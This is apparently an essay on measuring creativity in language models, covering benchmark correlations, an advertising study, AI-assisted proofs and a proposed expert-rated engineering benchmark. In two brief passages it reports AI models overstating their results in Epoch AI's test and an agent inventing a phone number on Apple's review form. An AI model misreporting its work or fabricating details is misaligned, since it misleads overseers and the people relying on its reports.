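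The results were similar for LiveIdeaBench, which tests research ideas. PACE correlated with it at 0.44, but after accounting for capability no test predicted it significantly. Schapiro and colleagues acknowledge that with 20 to 22 models they could reliably have detected only correlations of about 0.56 or more. LiveIdeaBench scores are only weakly related to capability (0.18), and one relatively small model, QwQ-32B-preview, beat much larger ones on originality. This could mean that having ideas is a separate ability from knowing things, that the score is noisy, or that the judges reward something else. The overall score averages originality with four other qualities, so a clear and feasible but ordinary proposal can do well.

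#### How far to trust the correlations

Most of these figures are based on few models. Specificity was calculated from 18 models for Kombine, 21 for Hivemind, 22 for LiveIdeaBench and 24 for NoveltyBench. The models come from ten developers, so many are closely related. The main analysis also includes 84 correlations, and about four would reach the usual 5% level by chance even if no test predicted anything. The DAT's three successes on writing are too consistent to be explained by chance, but they aren't independent, because the benchmarks rank overlapping sets of models. When the DAT was scored with GloVe, its usual embeddings, only its specificity on Mazur remained significant.

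Relying on one measure of capability can also inflate a creativity test's specificity. MMLU-Pro is an exam, and writing good stories may need general abilities that it misses, such as keeping track of a long set of instructions. Suppose a creativity test and a writing benchmark have nothing in common except general capability, with which they correlate at 0.7 and 0.9. Their correlation with each other is then 0.63. If MMLU-Pro measured capability perfectly, the specificity would be zero. If it correlates with true capability at 0.9, the specificity is 0.20, and if it correlates at 0.8, the specificity is 0.33, not far below the DAT's 0.39 on Chatbot Arena. Using several varied capability measures would make it easier to rule out imperfectly measured capability as the explanation for the DAT's result.

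The criteria are themselves benchmarks, and LLM judges score three of them, EQ-Bench, Mazur and LiveIdeaBench. Kombine, like the DAT, uses embeddings, in its case as part of how it scores surprise and originality, and this may have raised the correlation between the two, which was 0.69. Of the seven, only Chatbot Arena depends directly on people's choices, and among the writing benchmarks the DAT's specificity was lowest on it. It would therefore be more accurate to say that the DAT predicts what certain judges and users like in models' writing, somewhat better than an examination alone does.

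### What working advertisers preferred

The marketing study *Creativity Benchmark* uses a criterion closer to professional work. Researchers at the company Springboards.ai recruited 678 people who work in advertising, marketing and strategy, through bodies such as the American Association of Advertising Agencies, and showed them 11,012 pairs of anonymous answers from 16 models. Each answer was an insight or a campaign idea for one of 100 brands, and participants picked the one they would choose in a real review.

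The researchers turned these votes into a strength θ for each model, so that the chance of model *i* beating model *j* is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

DeepSeek Chat came first with a θ of 0.18, and the last model had −0.27. The difference of 0.45 means the best model would beat the worst about 61% of the time. Each model appeared in nearly 1,400 comparisons on average, so this gap is unlikely to be luck, but it is small given that the models included the ageing GPT-3.5 Turbo. Australian and British participants tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, and Americans preferred OpenAI's o3. These results would give an agency little reason to choose one model over another ranked next to it.

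Standard creativity tests hardly predicted the professionals' ranking. The same models answered questions modelled on the Torrance Tests, and GPT-4o scored the answers. Originality scores correlated with the professionals' ranking at 0.33 for finding new uses for objects, 0.13 for imagining consequences and 0.20 for writing short stories. Every model scored near the maximum for fluency and flexibility on the first task, so those scores couldn't separate the models. With only sixteen models, the interval around 0.33 runs from roughly −0.20 to 0.71, which is too wide for a firm conclusion. Another limitation is that a language model scored the tests. When three language models voted on the pairs of advertising ideas, agreement between their rankings and the professionals' ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, depending on the judge, its instructions and the type of idea.

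Here too, more varied answers were not always more popular. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the two models whose repeated answers differed most from each other, yet it ranked low for ordinary campaign ideas. A professional choosing between two answers can't reward variety, because they never see the other eight or nine answers the model would have given. Even this study doesn't show how the ideas would have performed in a campaign, because no client ran any of them.

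### Discoveries as a criterion

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems helped solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

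As evidence of creativity, a language model's proofs of open problems avoid two of the worst flaws of benchmarks. Their correctness doesn't depend on anyone's taste, so a judge's liking for polished prose can't affect it. The model also can't have memorised the proofs, because none existed, whereas it might have memorised the rarest uses for a cardboard box. A single case is enough to refute the claim that language models cannot contribute to important new results.

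Checking a proof by computer does not show where its ideas came from. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof but complained that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on. The complaint doesn't make the theorem any less true or new, but it does affect how much originality one should attribute to the system, since a new theorem can rest largely on somebody else's strategy. Judging that originality takes specialists who know the earlier work, as did finding the borrowed methods in AI-written research proposals.

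The human contribution also varies between cases. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This collaboration with an expert is not direct evidence of what Claude would do with the same problem without a mathematician.

#### The attempts nobody counts

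A list of a system's discoveries doesn't show how often it succeeds. If one system proves ten of the 20 conjectures it tries and another proves ten of 2,000, their lists of successes will be equally long. Repeated attempts can also hide a low success rate on a single problem. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each independent try has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 3,000 tries. Without knowing the number of tries, an observer can't distinguish that system from one that solves such problems nearly every time.

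A low success rate may matter little to the user in mathematics, because a computer can reject the failed proofs using only computing time, and the one correct proof is as good as if it had come first. No such checker exists for slogans, poems or most of chemistry. If one idea in a thousand is excellent, somebody has to read the other 999 or test them in a laboratory. A record of great proofs is therefore weak evidence that a model will be a productive source of ideas in fields where checking takes much more work.

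Comparisons between systems are also unreliable when failures go unreported. A company with more computing power can make more attempts, and its staff can choose problems they think are close to being solved. Records of human work have the same gap, since Torrance's checklists asked about accomplishments but not abandoned work. Comparing a person's successes with a model's would therefore be little help in predicting which is more likely to succeed at the next problem.

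Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported a test that counts failures. Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent one by human researchers, which the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their findings.

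This design has a known target and a measurable outcome, and Epoch published the result although the models failed. But it covers only one problem and two models. Epoch also chose a human method that had worked, leaving out everyone who tried to improve training and failed, so the comparison is harder on the models than one with a typical researcher would be. The test quickly went out of date because two newer models already knew of the method. They did better without fully solving the task, but their scores can't show whether they would have invented the method.

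If researchers used twenty such methods instead of one, each newer than the training text of every model in the comparison, and set a fixed budget per attempt, they could calculate the average share of the human gain that each model recovers, counting failures. They could then check whether, among equally capable models, those with higher scores on a test such as the DAT recover more of the gain.

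## A benchmark design that could be defended

Epoch AI could count its models' failures because a computer can measure how much a training method improves a model. Engineering design has no such measure. If a model proposes a new way to keep leaves out of a roof drain, someone who knows drains has to judge whether it would work and whether it is new. CreativityPrism leaves out inventive design because, Hou and colleagues explain, the field lacks automatic scoring.

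A benchmark could still support the modest claim that model A gives more new and usable ideas than model B on engineering design problems, according to expert judges. This claim covers one kind of work and one kind of judge, and it doesn't compare models with people.

### From the claim to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word such as "creativity", and the systematized concept is the definition researchers commit to. The instrument is the test with its scoring rule, and the measurements are the scores. Wallach and colleagues observe that AI researchers tend to go straight from the word to the test. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes validity problems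 as slippage between these levels, for example when the instructions for raters leave out part of the definition.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks for *Measuring what Matters*. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately on how to classify it, so these percentages are approximate. Bean and colleagues recommend defining precisely what a benchmark measures, stating what the definition excludes, and scoring its parts separately.

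In this design, an idea is usable if an engineer in the field would shortlist it for detailed study, given the problem's constraints. Its novelty is how much its working principle differs from those of the known solutions, which the experts see in a list. Each expert first decides whether the idea is usable and then rates its novelty from 1 to 5. The score is the novelty rating if the idea is usable and 1 otherwise.

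Suppose the problem is to keep leaves out of the drain on a flat roof, with no maintenance visits and less than $50 of parts. A mesh dome is usable but already on the list, so it scores 1. A float that tips the grating to clear it whenever the water rises might score 4. A drone that patrols the roof is new but exceeds the budget, so it also scores 1. The Conditional DAT also requires appropriateness, but only of a model's average, whereas this benchmark requires it of each idea. The benchmark reports the share of usable ideas separately, since a model could produce more usable ideas than other models but less novel ones.

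### Problems, wordings and answers

Practising engineers write 80 problems in five branches, such as civil and electrical engineering, and the organisers draw eight from each branch at random. Bean and colleagues found that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever material was easy to get. Their example is an exam taken without calculators, where the numbers keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score predicts little about harder sums.

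The problems stay secret until use, and all ten models answer them in the same week, because a problem counts as known once it has been sent to a developer's computers. Having language models write the problems would be cheaper. *The creative psychometric item generator* (Laverghetta, Luchini and colleagues, 2024) had models write everyday dilemmas, such as trouble with a coworker's roommate, for a creativity test. Other models answered the dilemmas, and an automatic scorer rated the answers for originality. The dilemmas that drew the most original answers then served as examples for the next round.

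Some of their filters would also suit engineering problems. They dropped dilemmas that were hard to read or that steered people towards two options with phrases such as "must decide". But choosing problems on which language models already score well favours models like the ones used. The scorer's ratings also correlated with people's at only 0.41 on unfamiliar dilemmas.

Each problem is written as a short brief, a letter from a client and a list of specifications, with the same facts and constraints in each. All three versions ask for ideas that are both new and usable, because a prompt that asked only for practical ideas would set a different task. The extra work is justified because, in the earlier experiments, adding a persona or changing the formatting reversed the ranking of two models.

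Every answer has to contain exactly three ideas of no more than 60 words each, and the organisers cut anything over that limit. The experts score all three ideas, so a model gains nothing from picking its best, and a missing idea scores 1. As Bean and colleagues suggest for strict formats, a model that gets the layout wrong may try again, so that the score doesn't measure how well it follows formatting rules. Each model answers each wording four times, in separate conversations, and the organisers record its version, its settings and how much reasoning text it wrote.

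### Known solutions and uncreative baselines

Before the test, two engineers spend two hours each on every problem, searching patents, catalogues and journals for existing solutions. They date the reference list so that readers can later check whether an idea was already known when the model gave it.

The list will miss some solutions, so a specialist also checks a random sample of 30 ideas per model from those the experts marked 4 or 5, spending half an hour on each to look for an earlier version. If the specialist finds earlier versions of a quarter of model A's sample and none of model B's, the organisers have to adjust A's average before comparing the two.

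The benchmark mixes three baselines with the models' answers. The first offers the same stock suggestions for every problem, such as adding a sensor or making the part modular. The second rewords solutions from the reference list, so an expert who calls them new isn't checking the list. The third uses a model's answers to a different problem, which are fluent but irrelevant. Each baseline supplies three ideas per problem, and together they add 360 ideas.

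### Seventy-two thousand ratings

If ten models each answer 40 problems in three wordings, with four samples per wording and three ideas per answer, they produce 14,400 ideas, or 1,440 per model. Five experts rating every idea would have to give 72,000 ratings.

In *Planning Missing Data Designs for Human Ratings in Creativity Research*, Forthmann, Goecke and Beaty reduced such loads by giving each rater only part of the material. They used three psychology students' ratings of 3,236 uses for a box and a rope. One student separated good answers from poor ones more than twice as sharply as the others and was also by far the strictest. They then simulated panels of raters who varied in these ways. When four raters marked every answer, the estimated quality of an answer correlated with its true quality at 0.83. When three raters marked every answer and a fourth marked a random fifth of them,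 the correlation was 0.80 and the cost was 22.5% lower.

Their cost estimate is based on a rater judging 500 answers an hour for $10, or about seven seconds per answer. Nobody can judge a drainage mechanism that quickly. If an engineer needs 90 seconds per idea and charges $100 an hour, 72,000 ratings take 1,800 hours and cost $180,000.

Splitting the work affects the comparison between models differently from the marks of single ideas. Four things make a model's average uncertain, and plausible variances for them, on the five-point scale, are:

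- 0.06 for how much the model's standing changes from problem to problem
- 0.50 for differences among its ideas on the same problem
- 0.80 for random error in a single rating
- 0.04 for how much an expert happens to like that model's style, even without knowing who wrote the idea

With N ratings per model and E experts, the variance of a model's average is

0.06/40 + 0.50/1,440 + 0.80/N + 0.04/E

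The standard error of the gap between two models is the square root of twice that. These variances are assumptions, but they give single-idea correlations close to those in the simulation.

| Panel | Ratings per idea | Total ratings | Hours per expert | Correlation with an idea's true quality | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 experts | 5 | 72,000 | 360 | 0.87 | 0.141 |
| 25 experts | 5 | 72,000 | 72 | 0.87 | 0.084 |
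| 25 experts | 3.2 | 46,080 | 46 | 0.82 | 0.085 |
| 25 experts | 2 | 28,800 | 29 | 0.75 | 0.086 |
| 25 experts | 1 | 14,400 | 14 | 0.62 | 0.089 |

Cutting the ratings per idea from five to two barely increases the error in the comparison, because random rating errors average out over 1,440 ideas, but it makes the scores of individual ideas considerably less reliable. The number of experts affects the comparison more. Twenty-five experts who each rate some of the ideas, with two ratings per idea, give a more precise comparison than five who rate every idea, because each person's taste counts for less. This also takes 60% fewer ratings.

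The best panel therefore has 25 design engineers, five in each branch, none of whom works for an AI company. Each rates ideas only from their own branch, in random order and without headings or formatting that might identify the model. Every expert gets the same share of each model's ideas, so a strict expert lowers every model's scores equally. Two experts rate each idea, except for a random tenth that all five in the branch rate to measure agreement. *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* explains how to calculate agreement when each rater has seen only some of the ideas. Including the baselines, the panel produces 33,840 ratings in 846 hours, or about 34 hours per expert.

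Taking one sample per wording instead of four would save more, cutting the load by three-quarters while raising the standard error only from 0.086 to 0.106. The first edition needs the repeated samples to measure how much a model's ideas vary from one try to the next, but later editions could probably do without them.

### When a judge model may help

A language model may rate ideas only after its ratings have matched the experts' on ideas it has not seen. This check uses the 1,440 ideas that have five ratings each. The organisers write and improve the model's instructions using the ideas from 20 problems, then test the model once on the ideas from the other 20.

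A benchmark should test its LLM judge against a set of human ratings only once, and collect new ratings before trying again if the judge fails. Hou and colleagues kept a metric in CreativityPrism only if human raters agreed at least moderately (a kappa of 0.4 or more, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and an LLM judge passed the Alternative Annotator Test, which compares the judge with a single human rater. That is stricter than common practice. But when their default judge failed, they tried another model, then an average of the two, and then the judge from the original study. If an unfit judge has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of three independent unfit judges passes is 27%.

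Even a judge that passes may favour one model, and the test half may be too small to reveal this because it contains only about 72 ideas per model. If the judge's mark typically differs from the experts' average by 0.7 points, a bias of almost a quarter of a point towards model A could go undetected. A lead of that size could decide the contest, so the judge may add ratings when models are far apart, but experts have to settle close comparisons.

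### Results that would sink the claim

The organisers publish the following rules before testing starts.

| Result | Rule |
|---|---|
| A baseline wins | Any baseline scores within 0.2 points of model A, or experts call more than a tenth of the misplaced answers usable |
| The ranking changes with wording | Model B leads under any of the three wordings |
| Capability explains the score | A's lead disappears after adjustment for several general examinations |
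| Experts disagree | Two experts' ratings of the same ideas correlate at less than 0.2 on average, or A leads in only one or two branches |

The rule on wording is strict, but a real lead usually passes it. If A is truly 0.2 points better and wording makes no difference, B would lead by chance under at least one wording no more than about 7% of the time. If B leads under one wording, the organisers can report that the result depends on the wording, but they cannot drop that wording.

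General capability is a different sort of threat. If model A has better ideas than model B because it is better at most things, a firm should still prefer A. But the benchmark would not be measuring inventiveness, and there would be no reason to pay engineers, because an ordinary exam would have ranked the models just as well. Ten models are too few for a convincing statistical adjustment, since a correlation among ten must reach about 0.63 to be significant. It is better to choose A and B in advance from models with nearly equal exam scores.

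Disagreement among experts weakens the claim most because the claim rests on their judgement. The published poets' ratings of haiku correlated with one another at about 0.33, so 0.2 is a low threshold. If engineers' ratings can't reach it, the definition of "usable" is probably too vague, and the organisers have to rewrite it and start again with new problems.

### Retiring problems and limiting reports

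*Evaluation Cards* (2026) collects 730 recommendations from 52 studies into a five-part framework that includes a benchmark's life cycle and reporting. The design proposed here uses each problem in only one edition. The organisers then publish the problems with the answers, ratings and reference list, and write 40 new problems for the next edition. At least three models from the previous edition also answer the new problems, which links the two editions. A result expires after a year, or sooner if the developer replaces the tested version.

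The organisers might report: "In March 2027, 25 engineers who did not know the source rated model A's ideas for 40 unpublished problems 0.3 points higher than model B's on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.13 to 0.47)." They may not call the result a creativity score, extend it to slogans or stories, or compare the models with people. They also may not rank all ten models, because ten models make 45 pairs, and about two of those pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level even if all the models were equally good. Only the pairs the organisers named in advance count as tested.

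### Six existing benchmarks

The table compares six benchmarks against the main requirements. Where the last column gives only a number, it is the correlation Schapiro and colleagues calculated between that benchmark and accuracy on the MMLU-Pro exam.

| Benchmark | Prompts | What "new" is measured against | Scorer | What an uncreative program could do | Link with general capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
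| DAT | One public task | Other words in the list | Embeddings | Outscore most models | Predicts writing scores beyond capability |
| Conditional DAT | 539 published cues | Other words in the list | Embeddings | Fail with random nouns, probably win with a greedy search | Predicted none of seven other benchmarks |
| NoveltyBench | 1,100 published prompts | The model's own earlier answers | Trained classifier and quality scorer | Vary a great deal but earn little utility | −0.32 |
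| LiveIdeaBench | Single keywords, easy to replace | What the judges know | Panel of language models | Insert the keyword into a stock proposal | 0.18 |
| CreativityPrism | Eight existing tasks | Differs by metric | Formulas and LLM judges | Score well on the DAT part | Largest models lead overall |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | 32 prompts | The judge's taste | A Claude model | Probably little, since a story has to hold together | 0.77 |

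Experts don't score the answers in any of the six benchmarks, and the developers would reply that most of them don't need expert scoring. That is fair for the DAT, if the claim is only that a model can name unrelated nouns. Nakajima and colleagues also limit their claims about the Conditional DAT, which they expect to generalise mainly to other verbal tests and describe as one component of creativity.

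Better scoring wouldn't fix one problem with NoveltyBench. Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much variety users want. Asked for the best car to buy in 2023, one person would probably give the same answer every time, while a crowd would name many cars. A model that always recommends the same hybrid could be failing to represent the crowd or giving consistent advice. The benchmark penalizes this repetition, which is reasonable when someone asks for a riddle but debatable when they ask for car advice. Its human comparison is also narrow, since the eight people who wrote answers all worked or studied at one university.

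*Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (2024), which introduced LiveIdeaBench, sensibly avoids relying on a single judge's taste by drawing the judges for each evaluation at random from several leading models. This can't correct preferences that the judges share. The benchmark also prompts models with only a keyword, which sets no budget or deadline that an idea could fail to meet, so "feasible" means much less than it would for the roof drain. The developer of EQ-Bench has taken steps against bias towards long stories and towards whichever story comes first, but the leaderboard still ranks stories by Claude's preferences.

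#### CreativityPrism

CreativityPrism is the broadest of the six, with tasks in divergent thinking, creative writing and logical reasoning. The reasoning tasks include coding problems that forbid common techniques and mathematics problems that require a solution unlike the known ones. Hou and colleagues sort 17 metrics into quality, novelty and diversity, convert them to a scale from 0 to 1, and average them. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest of the 17 models, at 0.695. Models too large to run on ordinary research hardware clearly outscored the smaller open models in writing and reasoning, but only slightly in divergent thinking, where the two groups' best scores were 0.77 and 0.74.

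The quality metrics mostly agreed with one another across tasks, as did the diversity metrics, but the novelty metrics did not. One novelty metric measures how far a story jumps in meaning from sentence to sentence, another measures whether a program differs from existing solutions, and their correlation across models was −0.25. Hou and colleagues explain that novelty is always measured against something, and that each task uses a different comparison. They regard the low correlations as a strength because no single metric could stand in for the rest.

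The explanation is convincing, but it is also a reason not to average the novelty metrics. When the measures disagree this much, a user can't tell from their average which sort of new idea to expect from the model. Hou and colleagues offer the overall score only for convenient comparison, and advise readers to use the task and dimension closest to their interest. Someone choosing a model for engineering would find no task close to theirs. The raters who checked the judges were computer scientists, except on one writing task that already had experts' ratings. The main results come from a single run.

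### Trials outside the benchmark

Some researchers think benchmarks of any kind miss too much. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call for a few long, messy, real tasks, with people reading the records of what the system did. In their first trial, an AI agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention by a person, after it forgot where some credentials were. The records showed that it had made up a phone number for Apple's review form, which a pass mark alone would not have revealed.

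Such a trial would be a good follow-up to the engineering benchmark. A workshop could take one highly rated idea from each model, have an agent develop it, and build the result. If the float jams on the first wet leaf, the experts were too generous in rating the idea usable. But the trial couldn't replace the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank models, because a few runs of the same system may differ more than two systems do. Judging the results also takes a great deal of specialists' time.

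*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) goes further and proposes evaluating what users achieve, both with the AI and afterwards without it. In engineering, this would mean giving some engineers model A and others model B for several months, comparing their designs, and then having them work unaided. A firm choosing between the models would learn more from that study than from any benchmark. But the designs would reflect the engineers' skill as well as the models' ideas, so the study would need many engineers, and it would test a different claim from a benchmark of the models' creativity.

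### Whether it costs too much

Hou and colleagues call human evaluation "prohibitively expensive" and note that new models appear nearly every week. Tan and colleagues also argue that tests relying on human raters don't scale, and they built a fully automatic alternative with 300 problems in each of three fields. A team of language models checks whether the solutions fulfil the task, and it processes about 63% less text than an earlier system of the same kind.

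They still needed people to show that the measure of variety was meaningful, and had three annotators compare three models on 50 problems. An automatic scorer can do the repetitive judging, but people have to keep checking it as models change.

The objection about price is correct. The ratings take 846 hours, writing 80 problems about 120, compiling the reference lists 160, and searching for earlier versions 150. At $100 an hour, the 1,276 hours cost about $128,000 for one edition, and new models will appear before the experts have finished. University groups are unlikely to pay that twice a year. For comparison, Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of their app trial at about $1,000 and the cost of an Anthropic experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler at about $20,000, and neither compares two models.

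The data-labelling firm Surge AI runs a writing leaderboard judged by expert creative writers, which shows that expert judging is workable for writing. Surge AI argues that visitors to crowd-voted leaderboards often spend only seconds on each pair of responses and miss faults such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. The firm has an interest in this conclusion because it sells human judgement.

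Much of the cost also comes from testing ten models when the claim concerns two. If only A and B were tested, with one sample per wording, the experts would give 1,440 ratings to 720 ideas, which would take 36 hours. The standard error would be about 0.11, so the test could reliably detect a lead of 0.3 points but would often miss one of 0.15. The problems, the reference lists and the search for earlier versions bring the total to about 346 hours, or $35,000. Most of that goes to new problems, and several laboratories could share that cost if they tested their models in the same week.
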